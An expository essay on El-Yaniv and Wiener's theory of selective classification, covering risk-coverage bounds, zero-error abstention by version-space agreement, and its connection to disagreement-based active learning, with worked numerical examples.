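# El-Yaniv and Wiener's theory of selective classification

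## Classifiers that may abstain, and how they are measured

Selective classification is the branch of machine learning that studies classifiers which may decline to answer. A program that screens medical scans might label most of them itself and leave the doubtful ones to a doctor. If it declines in the right places, its answers are wrong less often, but somebody else has to handle the rest. Engineers have built such programs since the 1950s, mostly under the name "classification with a reject option". In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) asked how much accuracy a learner can gain by declining and how often it must decline to get it, which most of the engineering work had passed over.

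### Learning from labelled examples

In binary classification, a learner receives m labelled examples, each an input x with a label of +1 or −1, drawn independently from a distribution P unknown to the learner. It uses them to produce a classifier f, a function that gives a label to every possible input. For example, the inputs could be body temperatures and the labels "ill" and "healthy".

The learner picks f from a hypothesis class F, a set of classifiers fixed in advance. When the input is a patient's temperature, a natural choice for F is the set of all threshold classifiers, each of which labels a patient ill at or above a certain temperature and healthy below it.

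In the realizable (noise-free) setting, some target classifier f\* in F gives every label correctly, so a single temperature threshold separates the ill from the healthy. El-Yaniv and Wiener assumed this throughout their 2010 paper. The agnostic setting drops this assumption. Some patients at 38.5 degrees can be healthy and some at 37.2 ill, so even the best threshold makes mistakes.

The version space contains all classifiers in F that label every training example correctly. If the warmest healthy patient in the sample had a temperature of 37.6 degrees and the coolest ill one 38.2, the version space consists of the thresholds between those two values. In the realizable setting, f\* is always among them, but the data do not determine which one it is.

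The disagreement region of a set of classifiers is the set of inputs on which at least two of them disagree. For the version space just described, this region is the temperatures between 37.6 and 38.2. A patient with a temperature of 39 degrees lies in the agreement region, where every surviving threshold gives the same label.

The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension of F measures how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that classifiers in F can label in every possible way. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, because they can label a single temperature either way, but no threshold labels the cooler of two patients ill and the warmer one healthy. Linear classifiers in d dimensions, which split the space with a flat boundary, have VC dimension d + 1. Flexibility makes it harder to classify with certainty, because when F can label a set of inputs in every way, a learner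 can't infer the labels of some from the labels of the others. El-Yaniv and Wiener built their hardest distributions from such sets.

### Coverage and selective risk

A selective classifier is a pair (f, g). The classifier f supplies a label, and the selection function g assigns each input a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the pair outputs f(x) instead of withholding it. Often g takes only the values 0 and 1, and then each input is either always answered or always rejected. El-Yaniv and Wiener measured such a pair by two quantities:

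Φ(f, g) = E[g(X)]

R(f, g) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / Φ(f, g)

The coverage, Φ, is the probability that the selective classifier labels a random input. The selective risk, R, is the average loss on the inputs it labels. With the 0/1 loss, where ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, selective risk is the error rate on those inputs.

Suppose the whole distribution consists of 100 equally likely inputs, and a classifier answers 80 of them and gets 4 wrong. Its coverage is 0.80, and its selective risk is 4/80 = 0.05. Selective risk is the share of all inputs that receive a wrong answer, 0.04, divided by coverage. Without that division, the figure would fall if the classifier answered fewer inputs, even if its answers got no better.

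Dividing by Φ prevents a classifier from lowering its selective risk merely by abstaining more often. If g ignores the input and accepts with probability 1/2, the numerator and denominator both halve, and the selective risk doesn't change. Abstaining lowers the selective risk only when f errs more often on the rejected inputs than on average. Suppose f would have mislabelled 8 of the 20 rejected inputs in the example. It would then have made 12 errors on all 100 inputs, so rejecting a fifth of them cut the error rate from 12% to 5%.

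Selective risk should be read together with coverage, because a classifier that answers one easy input correctly and rejects everything else has zero selective risk. At zero coverage the formula for selective risk divides by zero, but El-Yaniv and Wiener counted rejecting everything as a trivial way to reach zero risk. The learner can't compute selective risk or coverage exactly, because both depend on the unknown distribution P, so the theory consists of bounds on them.

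### The plane of risk and coverage

Each selective classifier can be plotted as a point, with selective risk on the horizontal axis and coverage on the vertical axis. The example is at (0.05, 0.80). For a given distribution, hypothesis class, number of examples m and tolerance δ, say 0.01, a point (r, c) is achievable if some learning algorithm outputs, with probability at least 1 − δ, a selective classifier with risk at most r and coverage at least c. The tolerance is needed because a random sample can be very unrepresentative.

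The risk-coverage trade-off is the curve that separates achievable combinations of risk and coverage from unachievable ones. A user who knew this curve could set a maximum error of 2% and read off the largest achievable coverage, or learn that no useful classifier meets that limit.

At one end of the curve, coverage is 1 and the learner must answer every case. This is ordinary learning, which theorists had studied thoroughly by 2010. At the other end, the selective risk is zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener required this with certainty, not just with high probability. They called it "perfect learning", though "perfect selective classification" is more exact. Only the coverage then depends on chance, because it varies with how informative the sample is. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that for finite hypothesis classes the coverage can come close to 1 under this requirement, though it is not obvious that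 it can exceed zero at all.

El-Yaniv and Wiener wanted guarantees that hold for every distribution, so they set the problem up as a game. The learner commits to an algorithm. An adversary who knows the algorithm then picks the distribution of inputs and the target f\*, and the sample is drawn at random afterward. A positive result is a pair of bounds, one on risk and one on coverage, that both hold with probability at least 1 − δ whatever the adversary picks. A negative result shows that there is a distribution on which no algorithm can do better than some limit. El-Yaniv and Wiener knew of no earlier negative results for selective classification, and without them nobody could tell whether a given reject mechanism was close to the best possible.

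### A price, a cap or a floor

Which point on the curve should a user want? The most common approach sets a price d for each rejection, on a scale where a wrong answer costs 1, and minimises the expected cost:

d · (1 − Φ) + R · Φ

With d = 0.3, the selective classifier in the example has an average loss of 0.3 · 0.2 + 0.05 · 0.8 = 0.10. Answering all 100 inputs would give an average loss of 0.12, so abstaining on some is better. With d = 0.5, the selective classifier's average loss would rise to 0.14, and answering every input would be better.

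The penalty for rejecting an input is hard to set, because it requires deciding, for example, how bad referring a patient to a specialist is compared with a misdiagnosis. Pietraszek (2005), in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, found in simulations that the number of rejected inputs depended heavily on this penalty, and proposed two goals that don't require one. The bounded-improvement model caps the risk and minimizes rejections, which suits a medical test that has to meet a set standard. The bounded-abstention model sets a minimum coverage and minimizes the risk, which suits an office where people handle whatever the machine rejects. If 100 cases arrive every hour and the staff can manage 20, the machine may reject at most a fifth, so coverage must be at least 0.80.

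El-Yaniv and Wiener declined to choose among the three goals, arguing that the right one depends on the application. A theorem about the cost formula helps only people who accept that formula, whereas separate bounds on risk and coverage serve all three goals, because each can be worked out from those two numbers. This seems right, and it is also practical, because a hospital can change how heavily it weighs referrals without needing a new theorem.

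### Chow's rule, when the distribution is known

In 1957, C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation worked out the optimal rule for rejecting signals in machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents (the paper is reprinted in Agrawala, *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977). Chow assumed that we know how often each character occurs and how worn print and electrical noise distort its signal. The machine can then compute the probability of each character given the signal it receives. It should name the most likely character if that character's probability is at least a constant β, and otherwise reject the signal. Chow proved that no other rule with the same rejection rate makes fewer errors.

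If each rejection carries a penalty d, the threshold β equals 1 − d. At d = 0.3, the classifier answers only when the most likely label has a probability of at least 0.7. With two labels, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so answering is always better than rejecting when d is above 0.5.

A second Chow paper, from 1970, derived the error rate from the rejection rate. When the rule is relaxed slightly, the inputs that move from rejected to answered are those whose probability of error equals the current threshold. Adding up the errors contributed at each step gives the total error rate. An operator can therefore estimate the error rate by counting rejections, which is cheaper than paying people to find mistakes. This works only if the classifier's probabilities are correct.

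When the distribution is known, it also matters little whether the user sets a penalty for rejecting, a cap on risk or a floor on coverage. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proved that all three lead to the same kind of strategy, which uses the classifier with the lowest expected loss, answers where that loss is below a threshold, and rejects where it is above. The three goals differ in how they set the threshold and how they treat inputs whose loss equals it. Suppose f never errs on half of the inputs and errs on the other half with probability 0.2, and the user caps the risk at 0.05. Answering only the safe half gives less coverage than the cap allows, while answering everything gives a risk of 0.10. The best selective classifier answers the safe half and a random third of the rest, for a coverage of two thirds and a risk of exactly 0.05.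 The definition lets g take values between 0 and 1 to allow this kind of random choice.

All of this requires the true probabilities, and Chow conceded that realistic noise statistics are hard to get. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and they proposed a separate threshold for each class. There was still little theory for learners that start from a finite sample. In 2004, Freund, Mansour and Schapire proved the first guarantee on both error and coverage that El-Yaniv and Wiener knew of. Their method takes a weighted vote over all of F and abstains when the vote is close. If the best classifier in F has error ε, the vote errs with probability at most 2ε and abstains with probability at most 5ε, plus terms that shrink as the sample grows.

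### "I don't know" in 1988

Chow's 1957 paper has a short section on an error-free system, so El-Yaniv and Wiener's claim that the zero-risk end of the curve "was never considered" is too strong. If noise can distort each character only within limits, some signals can come from only one character. Chow's machine identifies the character for those signals and rejects all others. It involves no learning, however, because its designer knows beforehand which signals these are.

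A closer precedent, which El-Yaniv and Wiener did not cite, is a paper on learning itself. In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Rivest and Sloan (1988) studied learners that output a program which can answer "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". They called a learner reliable if its program answers "Yes" only on positive inputs and "No" only on negative ones, without exception. A program that always outputs "I don't know" meets this condition, so they also required that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the program output "I don't know" on less than a fraction ε of inputs, under whatever distribution the examples came from. In the later terms, selective risk is zero with certainty and coverage exceeds 1 − ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Rivest and Sloan had therefore described perfect selective classification 22 years before El-Yaniv and Wiener. Kivinen (1989) took up the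 idea in *Reliable and Useful Learning*.

Rivest and Sloan used the definition quite differently. They wanted to learn, in polynomial time, any concept that a Boolean circuit of moderate size can express. Evidence at the time suggested that this was impossible from examples alone, so they added a teacher who breaks the concept into simple pieces and teaches one per lesson. Their example is the American tax definition of a dependent, where the teacher might begin with "my child or my parent". For each piece, the learner keeps every candidate formula that fits the examples, and treats the piece as settled on an input only if all the candidates agree there. In later lessons it discards any example on which an earlier piece is unsettled, so that it never builds on a guess. The finished program answers when the candidates for every piece agree. It can output "I don't know" for a great-great-great-granddaughter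 whose intervening relatives have all died, where an ordinary classifier would have to guess.

Both papers thus rely on agreement among the surviving candidates. Rivest and Sloan fixed the share of inputs the learner may leave unanswered and let it draw as many examples as it needs, within polynomial time and with the teacher's help. El-Yaniv and Wiener instead fixed the number of examples and asked for the largest coverage that any zero-error learner can guarantee. They used no teacher, and their main bounds assume no time limit. They also studied infinite hypothesis classes, where the guaranteed coverage can be zero.

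## Zero error by unanimous agreement, and how much it covers

A learner that must never be wrong can't guess, so it should answer only when the data leave a single possible label. El-Yaniv and Wiener turned this idea into a rule they called the consistent selective strategy (CSS). It has three steps:

1. Find the version space of the training data.
2. Take any classifier in it as f.
3. Set g(x) = 1 on every input x where the whole version space agrees, and g(x) = 0 everywhere else.

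In the temperature example, CSS labels everyone up to 37.6 degrees healthy and everyone from 38.2 ill, and it rejects the patients in between.

In the realizable setting, the version space always contains the target f\*, so f gives the correct label wherever all the members agree. This holds for every training sample, though an unrepresentative one can lower the coverage.

Most reject mechanisms compute a confidence score, such as the distance between an input and the boundary of f, and reject inputs that score too low. CSS doesn't use such a score, because even when an input is far from the boundary of f, another classifier that fits the data equally well may label it differently.

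### Why no zero-error rule covers more

El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that CSS has the largest coverage of any rule that guarantees zero risk with certainty. Suppose another rule, given some sample S, classifies an input x₀ that CSS rejects. Then the version space contains two classifiers, h₁ and h₂, that disagree on x₀, and the other rule's label matches one of them, say h₁.

The adversary now makes h₂ the target. It chooses a distribution that puts a small probability ε on x₀ and spreads the rest evenly over the inputs in S. The learner has some chance of drawing exactly S again, with the same labels, since h₂ also fits S. The rival then produces the same selective classifier, which incorrectly gives x₀ the label h₁ would.

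A guarantee that has to hold with certainty fails if there is any chance of drawing S again, however small. The theorem doesn't apply to a rule that is allowed to err on one sample in a million, and such a rule might cover more.

### Checking agreement one input at a time

The third step looks expensive, since the version space may be infinite and its agreement region may have a complicated shape. El-Yaniv and Wiener avoided computing the region at all. Their "lazy" version of CSS waits for a new input x, adds it to the training set with the label +1, and looks for a classifier in F that fits the enlarged set. It then does the same with the label −1. If both searches succeed, two members of the version space disagree on x, and the rule rejects it. If only one succeeds, its label is the answer. (The paper's formal lemma misstates this condition, but its proof uses the right one.)

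Some thresholds that fit the earlier sample label a patient at 37.9 degrees ill and others label that patient healthy, so the rule rejects the case. Every threshold that fits the sample labels a patient at 39 degrees ill, so that patient must be ill.

For linear classifiers, each search tests whether a flat boundary can separate the positive examples from the negative ones, so CSS requires two such tests per input. Fast algorithms exist for this test, and El-Yaniv and Wiener cited one that takes time of order m·r³ in the worst case, where r is at most the smaller of m and d + 1. They left open whether other natural hypothesis classes allow an efficient version.

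The same test can improve other reject mechanisms. If a mechanism rejects an input in the agreement region, it could answer that input instead and increase coverage without adding any risk. El-Yaniv and Wiener applied this correction to the usual distance-based rejection for linear classifiers and reported a better risk-coverage curve, but gave no figures.

### Finite hypothesis classes

A rule can be optimal and still reject nearly everything. For a finite class, El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, CSS has coverage

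Φ(f, g) ≥ 1 − ((ln 2) · min(|F|, |X|) + ln(1/δ)) / m

where |F| is the number of classifiers and |X| the number of possible inputs. With 100 classifiers, at least as many possible inputs, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 92.8%. The learner answers at least that share of inputs and gets all of them right, whatever the distribution.

The proof covers every group of classifiers whose members disagree on more than a small share ε of inputs. The members of such a group can all fit the m examples only if every example falls outside the group's disagreement region, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. There are at most 2^|F| groups, so the chance that this happens for any of them is at most 2^|F| · (1 − ε)^m. Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound. If there are fewer inputs than classifiers, counting the possible agreement regions instead gives a tighter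 bound, because there are at most 2^|X| of them.

Ordinary learning needs far fewer examples. A learner that answers everything with some classifier from the version space has an error rate of at most (ln|F| + ln(1/δ))/m, about 0.8% in the same example. This bound contains ln|F| where the coverage bound contains |F|, because its proof only has to rule out bad individual classifiers, while the coverage proof has to rule out bad groups of classifiers, and there are many more possible groups.

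The class of singletons shows that no better proof could avoid this loss of coverage. Each classifier in this class labels one input positive and all the others negative. While the learner has seen only negative examples, each new input rules out just one classifier, and the remaining classifiers disagree on every unseen input. A learner that must always answer can pick any remaining classifier and be wrong on at most two inputs, but one that may never be wrong has to reject every unseen input.

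El-Yaniv and Wiener made this precise with a distribution that puts most of the probability on one extra input, which every classifier labels negative, and so little on the others that the sample is likely to miss many of them. For 100 classifiers and 1,000 examples, their result implies that with probability at least 5% the coverage is at most about 98.8%, which means a rejection rate of at least about 1.2%. The guaranteed upper bound of 7.2% on the rejection rate is within a factor of six of the best possible, and both rejection figures grow in proportion to the number of classifiers, |F|.

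### A distribution that forces zero coverage

The bound is useless when both F and the set of inputs are infinite, and for some infinite classes no bound could replace it. El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that linear classifiers in the plane are one such class. They placed the inputs on two arcs that bulge toward each other and let the target be a line that passes between them, so that the inputs on one arc are positive and those on the other are negative.

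For any new input on the positive arc, a line can separate it from all the positive training examples because the arc bulges outward. The arcs are short enough that the line also misses the other arc, so it labels every training example correctly and the new input wrongly. The target labels the new input correctly, so the version space is split and CSS abstains. This happens for every input outside the sample, and a finite sample has probability zero under this distribution, so the coverage of CSS is exactly zero for every m. By the optimality theorem, no other zero-error rule does better.

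The problem is easy for a learner that may make mistakes. Standard bounds show, with 95% confidence, that any linear classifier that fits 1,000 training examples has an error rate below 8%. The learner can therefore predict almost every label with high confidence, but it can't guarantee that any particular prediction is correct.

### Counting the examples that matter

An infinite class doesn't always lead to this. There are infinitely many temperature thresholds, but a few hundred patients will narrow the disputed range to almost nothing. The difference is how many training examples determine the version space. For thresholds, only the warmest healthy patient and the coolest ill one matter. On the two arcs, every example excludes some line that all the others allow.

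El-Yaniv and Wiener called this number the version space compression set size, n̂. It is the size of the smallest subset of the training data that gives the same version space as the full training set. For thresholds, n̂ is at most 2, and for the arcs it equals m.

Hanneke (2015) shows in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* why a small n̂ means high coverage. He draws m + 1 examples, sets one aside at random as the test input, and trains on the others. If hypotheses in the version space disagree on the test input, its label would shrink the version space, so it must belong to the compression set of all m + 1 examples. The chance of this is at most n̂/(m + 1). The average rejection rate is therefore at most the average of n̂ over samples of size m + 1, divided by m + 1.

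If the inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and F is the set of thresholds on it, CSS rejects the gap between the closest examples on either side of the target. With m examples, the gap has an average length of about 2/(m + 1), unless the target lies very near an end of the interval. With 1,000 examples, CSS therefore rejects about 0.2% of inputs on average.

An average doesn't tell a user what to expect from one particular sample. For that, El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that with probability at least 1 − δ,

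Φ(f, g) ≥ 1 − (2/m) · [γ · ln(2em/γ) + ln(2/(a·δ))]

whenever γ is small compared with m. Here e is 2.718…, and γ is the VC dimension of the family of all agreement regions that n̂ examples can produce. The number a is a weight that the user assigns in advance to each possible value of n̂, for example 2^(−n̂), because n̂ is unknown until the data arrive. The learner can compute n̂ from the sample, so the guarantee adapts to the data at hand.

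The proof treats the selection function as though it were a learned classifier. Every training input gets the label "agreed", and any input outside the agreement region, which CSS rejects, counts as a mistake. The agreement region contains all the training inputs, so the selection function makes no mistakes on them. If the function comes from a family with small VC dimension, standard theory then implies that it makes few mistakes on new inputs, so CSS rejects few of them.

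For thresholds, the disputed range is a single interval, and γ is 2. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the formula guarantees coverage of about 96%. The true rejection rate is much lower than the remaining 4%, since in 95% of samples the disputed interval contains less than about 0.5% of the probability.

### Gaussian inputs

The two arcs are an artificial distribution, so El-Yaniv and Wiener also studied linear classifiers in d dimensions on inputs from a mixture of a fixed number of Gaussians (bell-shaped clouds of points). A positive example that lies among other positive examples adds no information, because every half-space that contains the others also contains it. Only the corners of the set of positive examples and of the set of negative examples can matter. Few points in a Gaussian cloud are corners, whereas every point on an arc is one. The expected number of corners grows only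 as (log m)^(d−1), so n̂ is at most of order (log m)^(d−1)/δ with probability at least 1 − δ.

To use their coverage bound they also needed γ. They bounded it by counting the flat faces that an agreement region can have, a number that rises steeply with n̂ and d. The resulting rejection rate is of order

(log m)^(d²) / m

times a factor that depends on δ. For a fixed d this goes to zero as m grows, and El-Yaniv and Wiener took it as a strong sign that perfect selective classification could work in many applications. The numbers don't support that. In three dimensions with a million examples, (log m)⁹/m is near 18,000, and a rejection rate can't exceed 1. The expression drops below 1 only after more than 20 trillion examples.

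The fault lay in the proof and not in CSS. Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv (2014), in *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, removed γ altogether. They proved that with probability at least 1 − δ the rejection rate satisfies

1 − Φ ≤ (10 · n̂ · ln(em/n̂) + 4 ln(2/δ)) / m

Their argument starts from the fact that n̂ examples determine the whole disagreement region. Any n of the m examples define a region. The other m − n examples were not used to define it, so if its probability were larger than ε, they would all fall outside it with probability at most (1 − ε)^(m−n). There are at most (em/n)^n ways to pick the n examples, and summing this probability over all of them gives the term n̂ · ln(em/n̂), whatever the region's shape.

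In three dimensions with a million examples, (log m)² is about 190. If n̂ has that value, the new bound on the rejection rate is about 0.02, down from 18,000. This leaves out the unknown constant and the factor of 1/δ in the bound on n̂. Including the factor of 1/δ at δ = 0.05 multiplies n̂ by 20 and raises the bound on the rejection rate to about 0.25, which is weak but no longer meaningless. Wiener and colleagues also restated the bound on n̂ to cover only Gaussians with independent coordinates. The new bound on the rejection rate is worse for thresholds, where γ was already tiny, because its larger constants reduce the guaranteed coverage at 1,000 examples from 96% to 84%.

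Hanneke then removed the logarithm, using the fact that the disagreement region can only shrink as examples arrive. The rejection rate is at most (16/m) · (2n̂ + ln(3/δ)), where n̂ is now the largest compression set size reached as the sample grows. If this maximum is still about 190, the bound falls from 0.02 to 0.006. In *Stable Sample Compression Schemes*, Hanneke and Kontorovich (2020) proved a bound of the same order that depends only on the final sample's n̂.

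Hanneke's paper also makes it possible to identify the classes that allow a coverage guarantee for every distribution, which are those with a finite star number. The star number of F is the largest number of inputs for which F contains a central classifier and, for each input, another classifier that differs from the central one on that input and on none of the others. Since n̂ never exceeds the star number, a class with a finite star number has a rejection rate of order 1/m under every distribution. If the star number is infinite, an adversary can make the central classifier the target and spread the probability over far more such inputs than the sample contains. Classifiers consistent with the sample then disagree on nearly all of those inputs. The class of thresholds is infinite but has star number 2, so it has the guarantee, while linear classifiers in the plane have an infinite star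 number and do not.

### Between zero error and full coverage

Many users would accept a few errors in return for more answers. El-Yaniv and Wiener allowed for this with a simple change to CSS. The learner still answers every input in the agreement region, but it also answers each disputed input with probability α. Raising α from 0 to 1 moves the learner from CSS to ordinary learning.

All errors fall on disputed inputs, and the learner answers a random share α of those. Its selective risk is therefore α times the error rate of f at full coverage, divided by Φ. For a finite class, El-Yaniv and Wiener combined this with the two bounds for finite classes and obtained, with probability at least 1 − δ,

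R(f, g) ≤ (1 − Φ₀/Φ) / (1 − Φ₀) · (ln|F| + ln(2/δ)) / m

where Φ₀ is the coverage guaranteed at zero error, with δ/2 in place of δ. With 100 classifiers, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, Φ₀ is 92.7%. At a coverage of 96.4%, halfway to full coverage, the risk is at most about 0.43%, and at full coverage it is at most 0.83%. The coin toss ignores any evidence about which disputed inputs are safer to answer, so a learner with a good way of ranking them could do better in practice.

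In the other direction, El-Yaniv and Wiener proved a limit that applies to every learner and every hypothesis class. The adversary takes a set of inputs that F can label in every possible way, as many as the VC dimension allows. It gives them so little probability that the sample probably misses half of them, and it picks their labels at random. On the missed inputs any answer is a coin toss. If m isn't very small, there is a distribution on which, with probability at least δ,

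R(f, g) ≥ (v/(8m) − (1 − Φ)) / (2Φ)

where v is the VC dimension minus a small correction for δ. The term v/(8m) is the probability of the missed inputs, and 1 − Φ is the share the learner can afford to reject. It has to guess on whatever is left over, and half of those guesses are wrong.

Both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/m, but the gap between them is wide. For linear classifiers in the plane with 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the lower bound rules out zero risk only at coverages above 99.97%, but on the two arcs zero risk is impossible at any coverage above zero.

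## The link to active learning

CSS rejects an input when the training data leave its label open. These are also the inputs whose labels are useful to an active learner, which chooses the labels it requests, because it gains no information from a label it can already infer. In stream-based active learning, unlabelled inputs arrive one at a time, and the learner either requests the label of each or lets it pass. The learner's label complexity is the number of labels it requests before its error rate falls to some target ε. Unlabelled inputs are not counted because they are assumed to be easy to get. A clinic, for example, can record thousands of temperatures a day, but a doctor has to examine a patient to find out whether that patient is ill.

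### The CAL algorithm

Cohn, Atlas and Ladner described the method now known as CAL in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (1994). With noise-free labels it works like this:

1. Start with every classifier in F as a candidate.
2. When an input arrives, check whether all the candidates give it the same label.
3. If they do, let the input pass.
4. If two of them disagree, request the label and discard every candidate that gets it wrong.
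5. When the budget for labels runs out, output any remaining candidate.

In the temperature example, CAL requests no diagnosis for a patient at 39 degrees but requests one from the doctor for a patient at 37.9. If the diagnosis is "ill", the disputed range shrinks to between 37.6 and 37.9 degrees.

When all the candidates agree on an input's label, that label is correct, and requesting it would rule out none of them. CAL therefore loses nothing by skipping such inputs, and after m inputs its candidates are exactly the version space that a passive learner would have after seeing all m labels. CAL requests a label when the input falls in the disagreement region of this version space, which is exactly when CSS, trained on the earlier inputs, would abstain. CAL can carry out step 2 with the same two searches that the lazy version of CSS runs on each new input.

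Each label CAL requests rules out at least one candidate classifier, so with 100 candidates it never needs more than 99 labels. For infinite classes, the number of labels depends on how fast the disagreement region shrinks.

### Adding up rejection rates

In *Active Learning via Perfect Selective Classification* (2012), El-Yaniv and Wiener used this match to turn coverage bounds into bounds on label complexity. The input at step i is independent of the i − 1 inputs before it, so the probability that CAL requests its label is the rejection rate of CSS after i − 1 examples. Adding up these rates over m steps gives the average number of requests.

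For thresholds on inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rejection rate after i − 1 examples averages about 2/i, and these terms add up to about 15 over 1,000 inputs. CAL's true average is about 14 labels for a target in the middle of the interval, because the first few probabilities are below 2/i. With those 14 labels, CAL reaches the same version space as a passive learner with 1,000. For a million inputs, it needs about 27. To halve its error, CAL needs between one and two more labels, while a passive learner has to double its total.

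A learner that has all 1,000 inputs in advance can sort them and find the boundary by binary search with 10 labels. CAL takes the inputs in the order they arrive and needs nearly as few labels.

The same sum works for any class with a fast coverage rate. If the rejection rate after m examples is of order (log m)^k / m, the number of label requests among m inputs is of order (log m)^(k+1). Standard passive learning theory shows that about 1/ε inputs, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for every classifier in the version space to have an error rate below ε. CAL's label complexity therefore grows no faster than a fixed power of log(1/ε). A passive learner typically needs at least on the order of 1/ε labels, so researchers call this an exponential speedup.

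Adding up averages bounds only the average number of label requests. To get a bound that holds with high probability, Wiener and colleagues applied their coverage bound after 1, 2, 4, 8, ... examples. The disagreement region never grows as examples are added, so each bound also holds until the next one is applied.

On the two arcs, where CSS has zero coverage, CAL requests every label and saves nothing.

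### Linear classifiers on Gaussian inputs

The main application in the 2012 paper was to linear classifiers on inputs from a mixture of Gaussians. El-Yaniv and Wiener obtained an exponential speedup for every target, including those whose boundary doesn't pass through the origin. But because they relied on their 2010 coverage bound, the power of log(1/ε) in their label bound grows like d², where d is the number of dimensions.

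Wiener and colleagues reduced this power to d. For Gaussians with independent coordinates, they proved a label complexity of at most order

(log(1/ε))^d · log(log(1/ε)/δ)

In three dimensions with an error rate of one in a million, log(1/ε) is about 14. Its ninth power, which appears in the older bound, is about 18 billion, far more than the million or so labels a passive learner needs. Its cube, which appears in the newer bound, is about 2,600. The second factor adds a little, and nobody has worked out the constant in front, but only the newer bound could guarantee that active learning needs fewer labels at this error rate.

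The power must depend on the dimension. El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that for some distributions of this type CAL must request at least on the order of (log m)^((d−1)/2) labels among m inputs. Suppose that the target labels every input positive, and consider the vertices of the whole sample's convex hull. When one of these points arrives, a flat boundary can separate it from all the earlier points. One candidate therefore labels it negative while the target labels it positive, so CAL must request its label. A sample from a single Gaussian has on the order of (log m)^((d−1)/2) such vertices.

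This growth looks slow only when d is small. In 100 dimensions, 1,000 Gaussian points are almost certainly all corners, because a boundary perpendicular to each point's direction separates it from the rest. CAL would then request all 1,000 labels. The argument applies only to CAL, which requests every label it can't infer, however little that label would help. A less thorough active learner might skip most of them and accept a small risk of error.

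### The disagreement coefficient

By 2012, researchers already had a standard measure for analysing CAL, which Hanneke had introduced in 2007. The distance between two classifiers is the probability that they disagree on a random input. Let B(f\*, r) be the set of classifiers in F within distance r of the target, and let ΔB(f\*, r) be the probability of its disagreement region. The disagreement coefficient is

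θ(r₀) = sup over r > r₀ of ΔB(f\*, r) / r

or 1 if this is smaller. It compares how much of the input space a group of nearly correct classifiers leaves in dispute with how wrong any one of them can be.

If the target threshold is 0.5, r = 0.1, and inputs are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, then the thresholds within distance 0.1 of the target are those between 0.4 and 0.6. The disagreement region is the set of inputs in that range, so it has probability 0.2, twice r. The ratio is the same for every smaller r, so θ = 2.

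On the two arcs, a line can cut off any input together with an arbitrarily small piece of its arc. So for every input, some classifier arbitrarily close to the target labels it differently than the target does, and θ(r₀) = 1/r₀, its largest possible value. For linear classifiers through the origin on inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, θ is within a factor of four of π√d when r₀ is small enough.

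A bound on θ gives a bound on coverage. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the version space has an error rate of at most

r = (2/m) · (v · log₂(2em/v) + log₂(2/δ))

where v is the VC dimension of F. The whole version space then lies within distance r of the target, so its disagreement region has probability at most θ · r. El-Yaniv and Wiener used this argument in 2012 to derive a coverage guarantee of the form Φ ≥ 1 − θ · r. For thresholds with 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, r is about 3.5% and the guaranteed coverage is about 93%.

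The two arcs are an unusual case. Wiener and colleagues cite Hanneke's result that θ(r₀) grows more slowly than 1/r₀ for linear classifiers whenever the inputs have a probability density. By the same step, the disputed share of inputs then goes to zero as r does, so the coverage of CSS tends to 1, though how quickly it rises can still depend on the target. The result does not apply to the arcs because a distribution on a curve has no density in the plane.

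Conversely, fast coverage implies a small θ. A classifier within distance r of the target fits m random examples with probability at least (1 − r)^m, which is about 37% when r is small and m is 1/r. For each input in the disagreement region of B(f\*, r), at least one such classifier disagrees with the target. So after 1/r examples, CSS still rejects that input with probability at least about 37%, and its average rejection rate is at least about 0.37 · ΔB(f\*, r). If CSS rejects few inputs after 1/r examples, ΔB(f\*, r) can't be large.

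### When the four measures agree

Wiener and colleagues joined these results into an equivalence. For a fixed hypothesis class and distribution, either all of the following hold or none does:

- n̂, the version space compression set size, grows at most polylogarithmically in m.
- θ(r₀) grows at most polylogarithmically in 1/r₀.
- The rejection rate of CSS is at most polylog(m)/m.
- The label complexity of CAL is at most polylogarithmic in 1/ε.

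The statements about n̂, the rejection rate and the labels refer to bounds that hold with high probability over the sample.

CAL requests at least n̂ labels, because the labels it requests determine the version space and n̂ is the size of the smallest set that does so. The corners of the Gaussian cloud are an example.

The equivalence assumes noise-free labels, a finite VC dimension and a passive learner that needs at least on the order of 1/ε labels. If passive learning needs far fewer labels than that, CAL may need few labels because the problem is easy, and its low label complexity then implies nothing about n̂ or coverage. The first three statements are still equivalent and still imply the fourth.

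The theorem describes growth rates, and its constants are too large for most practical uses. Wiener and colleagues bounded the number of label requests by n̂ times logarithmic factors. For thresholds, with 1,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, their formula gives about 9,700 requests, although CAL can't make more than 1,000 and makes about 14 on average. For a million inputs, the formula gives about 35,000, which rules out requests for 96% of the labels. Their bound on θ in terms of n̂ is never below 512, while the true value for thresholds is 2.

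The equivalence is more useful for classes in which one of the measures is easy to work out. Consider axis-aligned rectangles, which label an input positive if each of its k coordinates lies in a certain range. Suppose that the coordinates are independent and continuous and that every rectangle in the class contains at least a share λ of the inputs. The outermost positive examples fix the smallest rectangle that could be the target, and a few negative examples near each side limit how far the target can extend. Wiener and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

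n̂ ≤ (8k/λ) · ln(8k/δ)

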